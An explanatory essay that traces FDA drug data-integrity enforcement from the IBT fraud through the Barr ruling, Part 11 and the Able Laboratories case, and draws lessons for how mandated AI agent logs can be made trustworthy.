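# What drug data-integrity enforcement teaches about mandated AI agent logs

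## Drug records, AI agent logs and what each must prove

Drug makers in the United States must keep a written record of every batch of medicine they produce. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces this duty as part of current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), the rules on how firms make, test and document drugs. Over about fifty years, inspectors have learned much about how firms keep these records honestly and how they fake them. Lawmakers are now writing similar duties for artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. Both kinds of law raise the question of what makes a firm's required records of its own conduct believable.

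The firm that writes the record also loses money if the record shows a failure, and outsiders can rarely check the product. A patient cannot tell by looking at a tablet whether it will work. Testing destroys the tablets, so a maker can test only a small sample. The FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of 100 tablets tested from a batch of 2 million. Confidence in the rest has to come from evidence about how the firm made them, and most of that evidence is paper or data that the firm itself produced.

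### The batch record and one laboratory test

The main document is the batch record. It starts as a copy of the master record, the signed and dated recipe that a firm prepares for each product and batch size, and staff fill it in as they work. *Batch production and control records*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), lists thirteen kinds of entry, including dates, the equipment used, the weight of each component, laboratory results, samples of the labels, and the people who performed and checked each significant step. When a machine performs the step, the record must still identify the person who checked it.

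Some of these entries constrain one another. The firm must record both the actual yield and the percentage of the theoretical yield, the amount the ingredients should have produced. If 100 kilograms of material went in and 80 came out, someone has to explain the difference. The eCFR's *Production record review* requires the quality unit, the department that approves or rejects each batch, to review the records before the firm releases the batch. A yield outside the set range counts as a discrepancy.

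Laboratory results enter the batch record from a separate set of documents. Analysts often use high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC) to check whether a tablet contains the amount of active ingredient stated on its label. HPLC separates a dissolved sample into its ingredients and measures each one.

The first record gives the sample's source, quantity and lot number, and the dates on which someone took it and the laboratory received it. The analyst weighs the material, and the balance prints the weight. The analyst then prepares the sample solution, a standard, which contains a known concentration of the drug, and a blank, which contains none, and records each preparation. The vials go into the instrument in a set order, which the software stores as a sequence. According to the World Health Organization's *Good chromatography practices* (2020), the analyst should verify that order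 before the run and should also carry out a system suitability test, in which the instrument measures the standard repeatedly and the results must meet limits fixed in advance.

The instrument injects the sample into a stream of liquid, which a pump drives through a column packed with fine material. Some ingredients cling to the packing longer than others, so they leave the column at different times. A detector at the far end produces a curve called a chromatogram, with a peak for each ingredient. The software saves the raw signal with the instrument settings and the time of the run.

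The analyst still has no result, only a curve. To get a number, the software draws a baseline under the peak and measures the area above it, a step that chemists call integration. Because the area is proportional to the amount of drug, the content as a percentage of the label is

100 × (sample area ÷ standard area) × (standard concentration ÷ label concentration)

where the label concentration is what the sample solution would have if the tablet held exactly the stated amount. Say the two concentrations are equal, the standard gives an area of 1,000 and the sample gives 940. The tablet contains 94% of its label amount, and with limits of 95% to 105% it fails. If the analyst redraws the baseline slightly lower, the area might grow to 960, and the same tablet passes at 96%. For this reason the integration settings are as much a part of the evidence as the percentage. The WHO guideline allows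 manual baselines only in exceptional cases, by trained users who record a justification.

The remaining records are the calculation, a statement comparing the result with the limit, and the analyst's initials and the date. A second person then reviews the original records for accuracy and completeness, and signs. The federal rule on laboratory records, which FindLaw reprints, groups these records under eight headings, but the list is longer in practice. GMP Publishing's *Data integrity in the QC laboratory* lists at least seventeen kinds of data from chromatography testing, including pipette calibration.

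### ALCOA

Regulators use the acronym ALCOA for the qualities they expect of an entry: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. The FDA's 2018 guidance, *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP*, ties each word to existing regulations. The entries below are invented and continue the tablet test.

| Quality | What it asks | Good entry | Bad entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributable | A reader can tell who did the work | "50.2 mg, balance 4", under the analyst's own login | The same weight, under a login that the whole laboratory shares |
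| Legible | A reader can make out the entry and any correction to it | A wrong figure with one line through it, and beside it the right figure, the reason, initials and date | A wrong figure under correction fluid |
| Contemporaneous | The entry dates from the moment of the work | A weight that the analyst enters at 10:42, on reading the balance | A day's weights, which the analyst enters at 17:00 from memory |
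| Original | The record is the first capture of the data, or a true copy | The electronic file of the chromatogram, with its settings | A printout of the chromatogram, after someone has deleted the file |
| Accurate | The entry matches what happened | "94%, fails", when the test gave 94% | "96%, passes", when the test gave 94% |

The FDA does not accept a printout in place of the original file, even though both show the same curve, because nobody can reprocess a printout to see what a different baseline would have given. The FDA calls files that allow this "dynamic" records.

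The first four qualities are fairly easy to check by examining the entry and the system that holds it. Accuracy is harder to check because an analyst can enter a false figure legibly, on time and under the right login, and the entry will look exactly like a true one. A reader can catch it only by comparing it with something else, such as the raw signal, the balance printout or the amount of material left in storage.

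ALCOA also describes entries that exist, but a firm can mislead by leaving entries out, for example by repeating a failed test and keeping only the passing result. For this reason, the FDA defines data integrity as the completeness, consistency and accuracy of data, and the WHO's *Guideline on data integrity* (2021) uses a longer list, ALCOA+, that adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. Even when a firm has sound scientific grounds to exclude a result, the FDA expects the batch record to include the original result and the investigation that justified excluding it.

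### Metadata and the audit trail

The FDA gives the example of "23", which is meaningless without a unit such as "mg". Metadata is the information needed to interpret a value, including its unit, the time, the user, the instrument and the identity of the material. In the tablet test, "94%" is evidence about a batch only if the file links it to a lot number, a chromatograph, an analyst and a set of integration settings.

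Audit trails are a kind of metadata that is especially useful for catching manipulation. An audit trail is a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped record of how someone created, changed or deleted other records. Suppose the analyst processes the chromatogram at 14:10 with the approved settings and gets 94%, then redraws the baseline at 14:31 and gets 96%. The report contains only the second figure, so a reviewer who reads nothing else sees a passing tablet. The audit trail contains both figures, along with the user name, the settings and the analyst's stated reason for the change. The FDA therefore wants the people who review a record to review its audit trail too, and compares this to looking at cross-outs on paper.

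An audit trail records only what happens inside its own software, so it will not show a test run on a machine that has no audit trail. It is also of little use if the analyst can switch it off or reset the clock.

### Adulteration and the steps of enforcement

Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, a drug is "adulterated" if the firm fails to comply with any CGMP regulation in making it. The FDA says this does not necessarily mean that there is something wrong with the drug. The agency can ask a court to seize the product, or to order the firm to stop breaking the rules, without direct evidence of a defect. If the government had to prove a defect first, it would often need data that the firm controls, and a firm with poor enough records could avoid enforcement.

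So a missing laboratory record is a violation in itself. The FDA repeats this formula in its letters, as in December 2025, when it told Integrity Partners Group that its drugs were adulterated because its methods, facilities or controls did not conform to CGMP (FDA, 2025). Under this rule, a gap has serious consequences once an inspector finds it, but the rule does not help inspectors recognise a good forgery.

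Enforcement usually begins with an inspection of the plant. If investigators see conditions that may break the law, they list them on a Form 483 and give it to management on the last day of the inspection. The FDA says the form is neither a complete list of problems nor a final finding. Former FDA commissioner Califf writes in *The Much-Feared FDA Form 483* that firms can reply within 15 business days. The agency considers the reply along with the inspector's full report and the evidence from the site.

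The next step is a warning letter, a public statement that the firm has broken the law and must correct the violations. In its procedures manual, the FDA calls it the "principal means of achieving prompt voluntary compliance". The letter can come months after an inspection. Investigators visited a Pharmaceutics International plant in Cockeysville, Maryland, from February 23 to March 6, 2026, and the warning letter followed in August. In it the FDA (2026) warned that failing to fix the problems could lead to seizure and injunction.

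The agency can act faster against foreign plants. Once it places a firm on an import alert, border staff can detain the firm's shipments without examining them. According to the FDA's *Import Alerts*, the law lets the agency refuse products that merely appear to violate its rules, and the importer must then provide evidence to overcome that appearance. One standing alert, number 66-40, covers drugs from firms that have not met CGMP. If the agency no longer trusts a firm's records, the firm must find another way to show that its drugs comply.

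The most severe of these steps is a consent decree, a settlement that a judge turns into a binding order. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Deconstructing the Consent Decree* (2020) notes that the government often seeks an injunction against firms with a long history of violations and unfinished repairs, and that most such cases end in a negotiated decree. A decree can also bind individuals. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2022) names as defendants both Morton Grove Pharmaceuticals and its president, in his capacity as president. The agency usually follows the order of steps, but FDAnews' *GMP Primer* points out that it need not send a warning letter before it acts.

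### An AI agent and its log

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by using software tools. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model itself only produces output such as text, so other software, called the harness, has to open files or send requests. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness as the execution system around the model, which controls what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the agent's state is stored and when a run stops. The harness usually writes the log too.

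Pirch and colleagues follow an agent as it puts next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet for a user. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with instructions, descriptions of the available tools and stored information about the user, such as a location. The model replies with a tool call, a structured message containing a tool's name and inputs. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the list of messages and sends the longer list back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished. A simple log of the job might have seven lines.

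| Line | Content | Where the content comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, tool descriptions, the user's location | Harness |
| 2 | The request for a forecast in a spreadsheet | User |
| 3 | Call to the weather tool, with place and dates | Model |
| 4 | The forecast | Weather service |
| 5 | Call to the spreadsheet tool, with the figures | Model |
| 6 | Confirmation that the tool saved the file | Spreadsheet tool |
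| 7 | Message that the forecast is ready | Model |

The content comes from five sources, but the harness writes every line. If the harness prompted the user to approve line 5 first, it would also write the line for the approval. Depending on the settings, the user may see only the last message in the list on screen.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence in such a record by who wrote it. Lines 3, 5 and 7 are the agent's own words, which the paper calls narration. Lines 4 and 6 are tool output recorded by the harness. No line belongs to the third category, material from a party outside the harness. Checking line 4 without relying on the harness would require the weather service's own records, and checking line 6 would require opening the spreadsheet.

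The tablet test's records came from a balance, a chromatograph, an analyst and a reviewer. One firm employed the people and owned the machines, but a forger would still have had to make all the records agree. Only the harness writes the agent's log. The analyst's motive for cheating, to save a batch, doesn't apply to a harness, though the company that runs it may well have an interest in what the log shows. Software can also lose entries by accident.

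A batch record has to prove that staff followed the master record and that the batch met its limits, while an agent log has to prove which actions the agent took, on whose instruction, and what resulted. The agent log therefore has to cover the whole sequence of events in a run. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) calls this complete ordered record a trajectory, and includes errors, retries and human interventions in it.

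Logs do not always meet that standard. Dai and colleagues describe a case from SWE-agent, a widely used harness that accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent three calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call. The log it saved contained neither the reply nor the rejection. Each remaining line could have passed all five ALCOA tests, and an auditor with only that file would have had no reason to suspect a gap.

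## 1976 to 1993: fabricated tests and the first record-keeping rules

The FDA issued most of the record-keeping requirements described above in 1978. By then it had spent two years investigating a laboratory in Northbrook, Illinois. Companies had sent the laboratory's reports to the FDA as proof that their products were safe.

### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) tested drugs, pesticides and other chemicals on animals for their manufacturers. At its height it ran more than a third of the toxicology tests that private laboratories carried out in the United States.

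FDA staff inspected IBT in April 1976 and returned in the last week of June. On the second visit Adrian Gross, a veterinarian in the agency's drug bureau, and the pharmacologist Manfred Hein examined a 22-month rat study of naproxen, an arthritis drug that Syntex sold as Naprosyn. The FDA had approved the drug that March, and this appeared to be the only long-term study of whether it caused cancer. FDA officials described the findings at a US Senate hearing, transcribed in *Preclinical and Clinical Testing by the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1977* (1977). Original records were missing, the inspectors were unsure which animal was which, and the laboratory had not told Syntex about all the tumours.

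Other IBT studies had similar faults. Gross told the senators that even after two meetings with the laboratory, the FDA could not work out how many animals IBT had used in a study of triclocarban (TCC), an antibacterial agent in most deodorant soaps. The drug company Sandoz had written to the agency about a study IBT ran for it. According to the records of that study, some animals had died more than once, and others had disappeared and come back.

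FDA reviewers found one discrepancy by comparing IBT's preliminary and final reports on a rat study of Virazole, an antiviral drug. The reports gave different numbers of deaths for the same first six months. The reviewers could not tell from the reports which number was true, if either was, but the discrepancy gave the agency a reason to request the laboratory's internal records.

The law required the FDA to withdraw a drug's approval if the application contained an untrue statement of material fact, even an innocent one. But the agency first had to offer the company a hearing, and Naprosyn stayed on sale in the meantime. Syntex distributed more than 140,000 bottles of 100 tablets between December 1976 and February 1977. Richard Crout, who directed the drug bureau, told the senators that the FDA's case rested on untrue statements, not on safety. The agency had no proof that naproxen caused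 cancer, but there was also no sound study showing that it did not. That uncertainty would have kept the drug off the market before approval, but once the drug was approved, the government had the burden of proof.

The FDA also could not tell which other products depended on IBT's work. In November 1976 it had asked the laboratory for a list of all its studies. By late February the laboratory's lawyer had sent seven partial replies covering about 15 firms, and the agency did not know what fraction of the total they represented. Its chief counsel, Richard Merrill, told the subcommittee that the FDA had no legal authority to demand the list. The chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, offered to subpoena it.

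In 1981 a federal grand jury indicted IBT's president, Joseph Calandra, and three men who had managed its toxicology work. The indictment, *United States of America vs. Joseph C. Calandra*, was filed in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. It made these main allegations:

| Study | What IBT reported | What the grand jury alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Naproxen in rats | Blood and urine results from the end of the study | Nobody ran the tests |
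| Naproxen in rats | Findings from animals that died during the study | For many of the findings, nobody had examined the animal |
| TCC in rats | 480 animals, with data covering 24 months | Many more animals, a substantial number of them in the study for much less time |
| TCC in rats | No distinguishable effect on the testes at the lowest dose | IBT's own pathologist had found toxic effects at that dose |
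| A herbicide and a pesticide in mice | 18 months of feeding | The studies lasted 14 months |
| A herbicide and a pesticide in mice | A comparison group that ate benzidine, which causes cancer | The group did not exist |

In October 1983 a jury convicted three of the four men of mail fraud, and two of those three also of making false statements to the government. The Christian Science Monitor's *3 former officials found guilty in lab fraud case* reported that later tests by other laboratories had shown the products to be safe. The fabricated reports had therefore reached the right conclusion, but for several years neither the FDA nor the public had a sound basis for believing it.

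Conditions in the animal rooms may explain part of the fraud. Schneider's *Faking It* describes a room staff called the "Swamp", where IBT had installed an automatic watering system in 1970. The system rarely worked. Its nozzles sprayed the cages continually, mice drowned in their feeding troughs and rats died of exposure. A laboratory that loses animals this way cannot deliver the two-year study it has sold. It can start again, admit the loss, or replace the dead animals and report fewer deaths. The grand jury alleged the last of these in the TCC study.

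### The rules of 1978

The FDA published its good laboratory practice (GLP) rules for animal safety studies in December 1978, and they took effect in June 1979. *USA Population Safety at Risk*, an account from RQA, an association of research quality professionals, says that the agency had surveyed other laboratories before publishing the rules and found the problems at more than one company.

Several provisions correspond closely to what had gone wrong at IBT. Staff must label each specimen with the study, the animal or other test system, the type of specimen and the date of collection. They must record data "directly, promptly, and legibly in ink", date each entry on the day they make it, and sign or initial it. Anyone who changes an entry must leave the original readable. Each laboratory must also keep a master schedule of all its studies, listing the substance, sponsor and current status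 of each. The FDA could not get this list from IBT in 1977. If a laboratory refuses an inspection, the FDA will not consider its study in support of an application.

The FDA published the CGMP rules for drug manufacture in September 1978, a few months before the GLP rules. The CGMP rules were not a response to IBT, since the FDA had proposed them in February 1976, before its inspectors went to Northbrook. The two sets of rules still have much in common.

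| Subject | GLP rules (animal studies) | CGMP rules (manufacture) |
|---|---|---|
| Time of entry | Staff record data promptly and date each entry on the day | Staff document production and laboratory work at the time of performance |
| Names | The person who enters the data signs or initials the entry | The batch record identifies who performed, and who supervised or checked, each significant step |
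| Completeness | The laboratory keeps the raw data, meaning the first record of each observation or an exact copy | Laboratory records include "complete data derived from all tests necessary to assure compliance" |
| Review | A quality assurance unit, separate from the people running the study, checks the final report against the raw data | A second person reviews the original laboratory records for accuracy, completeness and compliance with standards, and signs |

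The rules made fabrication harder, because anyone who made up a blood result now needed a matching specimen label, a dated worksheet and someone willing to sign for it.

The rules relied on the firm's own employees to check its work. The grand jury alleged that an internal IBT audit had documented the false mouse studies in April 1976, the same month as the FDA's first visit, and that the defendants concealed the results from the customer until July 1977. A quality assurance unit is separate from the people who run a study, but the same management employs both and could still hide the unit's findings.

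Fabrication also continued. In March 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency announced that it was investigating Craven Laboratories of Austin, Texas, over allegedly falsified data that pesticide makers had used to win approvals.

### Where ALCOA came from

The FDA had now written down the qualities of a good record, but it had no short name for them until an official needed to fit them on a slide. Woollen (2010) wrote in *Data Quality and the Origin of ALCOA* that he moved to the FDA's Office of Enforcement in the early 1990s after 15 years as a field investigator. A year later his superior, Paul Lepore, retired. Lepore had been a principal architect of the GLP rules and an experienced speaker on them. Woollen inherited his speaking engagements and, by his own account, panicked.

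He made up acronyms to help him remember his points, and chose this one because the aluminium company Alcoa was a familiar name. Once, when he ran out of space on a slide, he typed only "ALCOA". At least one listener asked what the government jargon meant, and he explained it so often that quality professionals adopted the acronym. He could not remember the date or the occasion.

Woollen traced the five qualities themselves to the FDA's regulations, above all to the GLP clause on recording data, and claimed no credit for them. That clause covers four of them fairly directly, but he called accuracy an "implied" element. In his view, the GLP rules come closest to requiring accuracy when they require the quality assurance unit to confirm that the reported results match the raw data.

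### Bribery and borrowed pills

In the generic drug scandal of 1988 to 1992, firms corrupted FDA reviewers and test samples. A 1984 law had made it much easier to sell a copy of a drug whose patent had expired. Instead of repeating the original clinical trials, the maker had to show bioequivalence, meaning its version delivered the same amount of drug into the blood at about the same speed as the brand-name product. The first copies to reach pharmacies tended to win the largest sales, so an early place in the FDA's review queue was worth a great deal of money.

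Mylan, a generic drug maker, suspected that rivals were getting favours and hired private investigators, who searched the household rubbish of Charles Chang, a branch chief in the FDA's generic drug division. Mylan took the evidence to John Dingell's House of Representatives subcommittee, which opened an investigation in 1988. In 1989 Chang and two other FDA employees pleaded guilty to charges over payments and gifts from generic drug companies.

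Investigators then found that some firms had also cheated on the tests. Vitarine Pharmaceuticals wanted to sell a copy of the blood pressure drug Dyazide and used Dyazide itself in place of its own product in the bioequivalence study. Bolar Pharmaceutical also substituted brand-name drugs for its own. It pleaded guilty in 1991 and agreed to pay a $10 million fine.

Substitution is harder to detect than the fraud at IBT. In a bioequivalence study, volunteers take the brand-name drug on one occasion and the copy on another, and a laboratory measures the drug in their blood after each. If both doses are the brand-name drug, the results will match. The laboratory can draw the blood on schedule, run every sample and record every value honestly. The only false entry is the name of the product in the second dose, which the supplier of the pills recorded before the laboratory's records began. An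 auditor could check the whole study against its raw data and find nothing wrong.

The pills themselves can settle the question. In 1990 the FDA began to require reserve samples of both products from such studies, so that its chemists could test what the volunteers had taken.

The agency also changed how it dealt with firms that had deceived it. On September 10, 1991 it published a policy on fraud, untrue statements, bribery and illegal gratuities, now known as the Application Integrity Policy. If a firm's wrongful acts raise significant doubts about the reliability of its data, the FDA ordinarily stops the scientific review of its pending applications and first assesses whether the data are valid. To be released from the policy, the firm has to cooperate with the investigation, identify the people involved and remove them from positions of authority over FDA matters. It must also have outside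 experts help search for all the wrongful acts, and commit to a written plan for preventing more.

In the Naprosyn case, the FDA found one bad study and had to argue about it while the drug stayed on sale. Under the 1991 policy, proven dishonesty in one application can halt a firm's other applications, including any whose data look sound. This makes sense if the same people produced all of them, but it is harsh on honest staff and on patients waiting for a cheaper drug. The policy works best on applications still under review, because the firm cannot sell the product until the agency approves it. In 1992, Congress gave the FDA power to bar people convicted of such offences from working for drug applicants.

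### Testing into compliance

A laboratory can also mislead a regulator by testing into compliance, which requires no false entries or borrowed pills. It tests a genuine sample, gets a failing result, retests until it gets a pass, and reports only the pass.

Suppose a tablet must contain at least 90% of its stated amount of drug, and a batch really contains 88.3%. If the test's random error has a standard deviation of two percentage points, about one test in five will come out at 90% or more by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one pass in *n* tries is

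1 − (1 − 0.2)ⁿ

The chance of at least one pass is then 49% in three tests, 67% in five and 89% in ten. A laboratory willing to test the batch ten times will usually obtain a passing certificate, and that certificate will describe a real measurement. Repeat tests on one sample are not fully independent, since an error in preparing the sample would affect them all, but the figures show why the number of attempts matters. The requirement for complete data from all tests lets a reviewer see the nine failures alongside the one pass and conclude that the batch is bad.

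A ban on retesting would make careful firms, which test more, throw away more good medicine. If a good batch fails any single test 2% of the time because of random error or an analyst's slip, a firm that runs 50 tests on it has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of at least one failure. Without retesting, one failure would be enough to reject the batch.

### The Barr ruling

The FDA and Barr Laboratories took these two positions to court. Barr made generic drugs in Northvale, New Jersey, and Pomona, New York. In 1989 inspectors faulted it for leaving retests unexplained, among other things. By February 1992 their lists for the two plants contained 75 and 47 criticisms. Barr sued the agency that April over what it called ad hoc regulation, and the government sued Barr in June. Judge Alfred Wolin compared the parties to "a humorless warden and his uncooperative prisoner" when he decided *United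 States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc* for the US District Court for the District of New Jersey on February 4, 1993.

The government argued that a batch fails whenever a single result falls outside its limits, unless the firm can show that the result was invalid. Barr argued that a batch fails only if further testing confirms the bad result. The judge rejected both views. He found the government's position extreme because it would condemn a batch if one tablet in a million tested gave a bad result. He called such a result an "out-of-specification result" rather than a failure.

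He required the firm to look for the cause before it tested again. An out-of-specification result can come from a laboratory error, an operator's mistake in the plant or a fault in the manufacturing process. The analyst must report the result to a supervisor, and the two must check the notebook, the calculations and the instrument, and document each step. If they find a laboratory error, a limited retest replaces the first result. If they find nothing, the firm may retest more extensively. If the fault lies in the plant, the first result was correct, and the judge ruled out further retests "for purposes of testing a product into compliance". Every investigation must end in a written report within 30 business days.

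The judge set no fixed number of retests. An FDA inspector had testified that three passes out of four or five out of six would not overcome a bad result, but that seven out of eight possibly would. The judge put this in a footnote and left the number to scientific judgment, in light of the product's history. The firm must, however, decide in advance when testing will stop, and reject the batch if the results are still unsatisfactory at that point.

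Under Barr's fixed rule, when the laboratory found no explanation for a bad result, two more analysts retested the sample. Barr released the batch if both retests passed and the average of all three results was within limits. This was far stricter than unlimited testing. In the example above, where a bad batch passes one test in five, Barr's rule would release it at most 23% of the time, compared with 20% for a single test. The rule was weakest near the limit, where a batch with an even chance of passing each test would be released up to 62.5% of the time.

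One witness gave the example of a drug with a lower limit of 90 that tests at 89, 91 and 91. The average is 90.3, so Barr's procedure would release the batch, even though the three results are too close together to show whether the batch meets the limit. The judge held that Barr could not rely on this averaging rule and that its popularity at other firms did not help, because a court cannot rely on "industry practice alone" (*United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc*, 1993).

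The government asked for the recall of fifteen batches, and the judge ordered twelve. One of the twelve was aspirin with codeine. One of the first ten tablets tested contained 64.8% of its stated codeine, below the absolute minimum of 75%. Barr tested fifty more, all of which passed, and released the batch. The judge ordered a recall because Barr had no reason to think that the first ten tablets were unrepresentative. He let a batch of propylthiouracil, a thyroid drug, stay on the market after a similar bad result and passing retests. Unlike with the codeine batch, Barr had a written reason for setting the first result aside. It had documented what the analyst did wrong and repeated the test with the correct standards.

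Record-keeping took up a small part of the opinion. The government alleged that Barr had misplaced records, written test data on scrap paper and entered only averages in batch records. An expert found the laboratory's records complete by October 1991, but the judge still ruled that firms must record individual results and write them directly in notebooks, not on scrap paper to be copied later. Without the individual results, a reviewer could not tell that a passing average came from 89, 91 and 91.

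The judge granted the injunction in part. He refused to shut Barr down because it had improved so much, though he noted that the threat of the lawsuit had prompted the improvements. Barr had to stop distributing 24 products until it proved that its processes for making them were reliable. It could keep selling another 15 while it did the same for them, provided that it retested existing batches by the court's rules.

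The ruling bound only Barr, but the FDA used it much more widely. According to *QC Lab Data Must Be Kept and Investigations Documented*, a report in the drug industry newsletter the Pink Sheet, the agency sent a summary to its district offices and added the relevant parts to its guide for inspecting laboratories. An FDA compliance official told the industry that many of the major enforcement actions of the previous two to three years involved poor responses to out-of-specification results. In the guide, the FDA also told its staff to compare a laboratory's raw data with the figures in the firm's application. That comparison works only if the raw data include the failures, and in later cases laboratories hid failures by running trial injections and leaving them out of the official file.

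Pink Sheet's *Barr Labs Out-of-Spec Test Results for All Reintroduced Products Must Be Reported* describes a later consent order from the same judge that put Barr under a stricter duty. When Barr brought back a suspended product, it had to report every out-of-specification result on that product to the FDA for two years after the agency approved the product's validation.

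## 1997 to 2013: electronic records, Able Laboratories and Ranbaxy

The FDA wrote its 1978 rules for paper records. By the 1990s many laboratories kept their results on computers, where users could overwrite a number without leaving a trace and could not sign by hand. Drug makers asked the FDA to say when it would accept electronic records in place of paper, as Huber notes in *21 CFR 11 Overview of the Final Document and its New Scope* (2005).

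### Part 11

The FDA responded in March 1997 with a rule, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), which took effect that August. The industry calls it Part 11, after its place in the federal code (21 CFR Part 11). Firms did not have to keep electronic records, but those that kept required records on a computer had to meet certain conditions before the FDA would treat those records as equal to paper.

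The firm had to validate its software by testing it and documenting that it worked as intended and could detect altered records. It had to limit access to authorised people and check each user's authority for each operation, so that an analyst could not, for example, use an administrator's right to delete files. The software had to generate an audit trail, and no change could hide the earlier value. An electronic signature had to show the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. The firm also had to link each signature to its record so that nobody could copy it onto another by ordinary means.

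In the tablet test, software that meets Part 11 would keep both the failing 94% and the passing 96%. But the rule did not require the firm to read its audit trail, only to keep it for as long as the record and let the FDA inspect and copy it.

Part 11 also did not add to the list of records a firm must keep. That list came from older regulations, such as the CGMP rules, that the FDA calls "predicate rules".

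### The retreat of 2003

Companies soon objected to the cost. The FDA had followed the rule with an enforcement policy and several draft guidance documents on subjects such as validation and time stamps, and firms feared that inspectors would apply them to almost every computer they owned. The FDA's *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003) summarises their complaints. Companies said some interpretations of the rule would restrict the use of electronic technology, which the FDA had meant to encourage. They also said these interpretations would cost far more than expected when the rule was drafted and would discourage innovation without much benefit to public health. The complaints centred on validation, audit trails, the copying and long-term storage of records, and older computer systems.

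In February 2003 the agency withdrew the drafts and the enforcement policy, and in September it issued the new guidance. The agency said it would interpret the scope of Part 11 narrowly. If a firm printed its electronic records and relied on the paper, Part 11 would generally not apply. A firm could also move its records to paper or microfilm and delete the electronic version if it preserved their content and meaning and met the predicate rules.

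For the records that Part 11 still covered, the FDA stopped enforcing the rule's requirements on validation, audit trails, copying and retention. It advised firms to use a documented risk assessment to decide whether they needed an audit trail. It still enforced access limits, authority checks and the rules on signatures. It also still enforced the predicate rules, which required laboratories to keep complete data from all their tests.

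The FDA called this a temporary arrangement while it prepared to revise the rule, but seven years later it was still deciding whether to do so. *Data Integrity in the FDA-Regulated Laboratory* (McCulloch, Woodson and Long, 2014) reports that the agency announced in 2010 that its inspectors would look at Part 11 again, partly to learn whether firms still misunderstood it.

One explanation for the retreat is that the rule was too broad. It covered every FDA programme, and it set the same conditions for a chromatograph used to decide whether a batch is fit for sale as for far less important systems. The 2003 guidance supports this view, because the FDA conceded in it that broad interpretations could lead to unnecessary controls and said that validation would not matter for a word processor used only to write procedures.

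The other explanation is that firms treated the rule as a list of features to buy and document, and paid little attention to its purpose of making an electronic record as believable as a signed page. The Able Laboratories case supports parts of both explanations.

### Able Laboratories

Able made generic drugs in New Jersey, including painkillers and heart medicines. Its sales rose from about $54 million in 2002 to more than $103 million in 2004. Able attributed the growth mainly to new FDA-approved products, according to a court complaint by the US securities regulator, the SEC (2007).

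In 2005 a newly hired chemist at Able Laboratories found a bottle of tablets that failed its shelf-life test and took it to the manager of quality assurance. Princeton Info's *Able Laboratories Turns Toes Up*, which summarises an investigation by the Star-Ledger newspaper, says she and three executives then reported the company to the FDA. Four inspectors arrived on May 2 and spent 29 working days at the firm.

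FDA investigators opened the files in the laboratory's chromatography software and compared them with the results that Able had reported. In the Form 483, the FDA (2005) listed dozens of cases in which the two did not match.

| Drug and test | Limit | Result in the data files | Result Able reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atenolol, a heart drug: share of the drug that a tablet released in the test liquid | At least 85% | 30.9% | 102.8% |
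| Diphenoxylate and atropine, for diarrhoea: atropine content after 21 months | 80% to 120% | 78.4% | 90.4% |
| Propoxyphene and acetaminophen, a painkiller: propoxyphene in one tablet | 85% to 115% | 117.8% | 104.2% |
| Prochlorperazine suppositories, for nausea: largest unknown impurity after 12 months | At most 0.2% | 0.56% | 0.14% |

Staff had produced the passing figures by swapping vials, changing the settings that turn a chromatogram into a number, and cutting and pasting chromatograms. In one case they changed the headings on the chromatograms so that a reviewer would think the injections had run in the normal order.

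They also changed sample weights. An assay result is the measured amount of drug as a percentage of the amount a sample of that weight should contain, so entering a lower weight raises the result. For one propoxyphene batch, an analyst kept changing the weight until the result passed, which raised the reported content from 89.9% to 95.9%. If nothing else changed, a weight about 6% too low would have been enough to do this.

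Able's written procedures were sound. One told chemists to set the number of retests before they started, and another limited an investigation to 30 working days. Both followed the Barr ruling closely. But the inspectors found that the laboratory routinely retested or reprocessed failing samples without investigating. This is checkbox compliance, in which a firm has the required procedures but does not follow them.

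### How Able passed its earlier inspections

McDowall (2025) writes in *Able Laboratories Fraud Case* that Able had passed several pre-approval inspections, which the FDA conducts before it approves a product. The inspectors read paper records, which looked adequate. Redica's list of inspections, *Able Laboratories Inc*, shows two visits in 2004 and one in February 2005 that ended in a Form 483, about ten weeks before the inspection that exposed the fraud.

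Able's annual reports to the FDA contained only passing results. In March 2004 the company asked the agency to let it stop testing whether the powder for its propoxyphene tablets was evenly mixed. It supported the request with data from recent batches but left out failing results for twelve of them. In one of the twelve, a powder sample contained 238.5% of the intended propoxyphene. After reviewing the false data, the FDA approved the request six months later, which removed a test that the product was failing.

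The company's internal checks could not work either, because Shashikant Shah, a vice president, ran the testing laboratory, the quality assurance department that was supposed to check it, and the office that dealt with the FDA. The FDA (2012) barred Shah from the industry for five years and said he had directed false entries in chemists' notebooks for a lithium product, which the agency approved in April 2003. A second person may have reviewed each of those notebooks, as the CGMP rules require, but Able's reviewers were often supervisors who took part in the fraud. The Department of Justice charged one of them, Dilip Patel, with ordering a chemist to falsify results on Shah's instructions.

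According to McDowall, management demanded that every batch pass, and chemists risked being fired if one did not. Princeton Info reports that nineteen of the chemists had come from India on work visas and would have had to leave the country if they lost their jobs.

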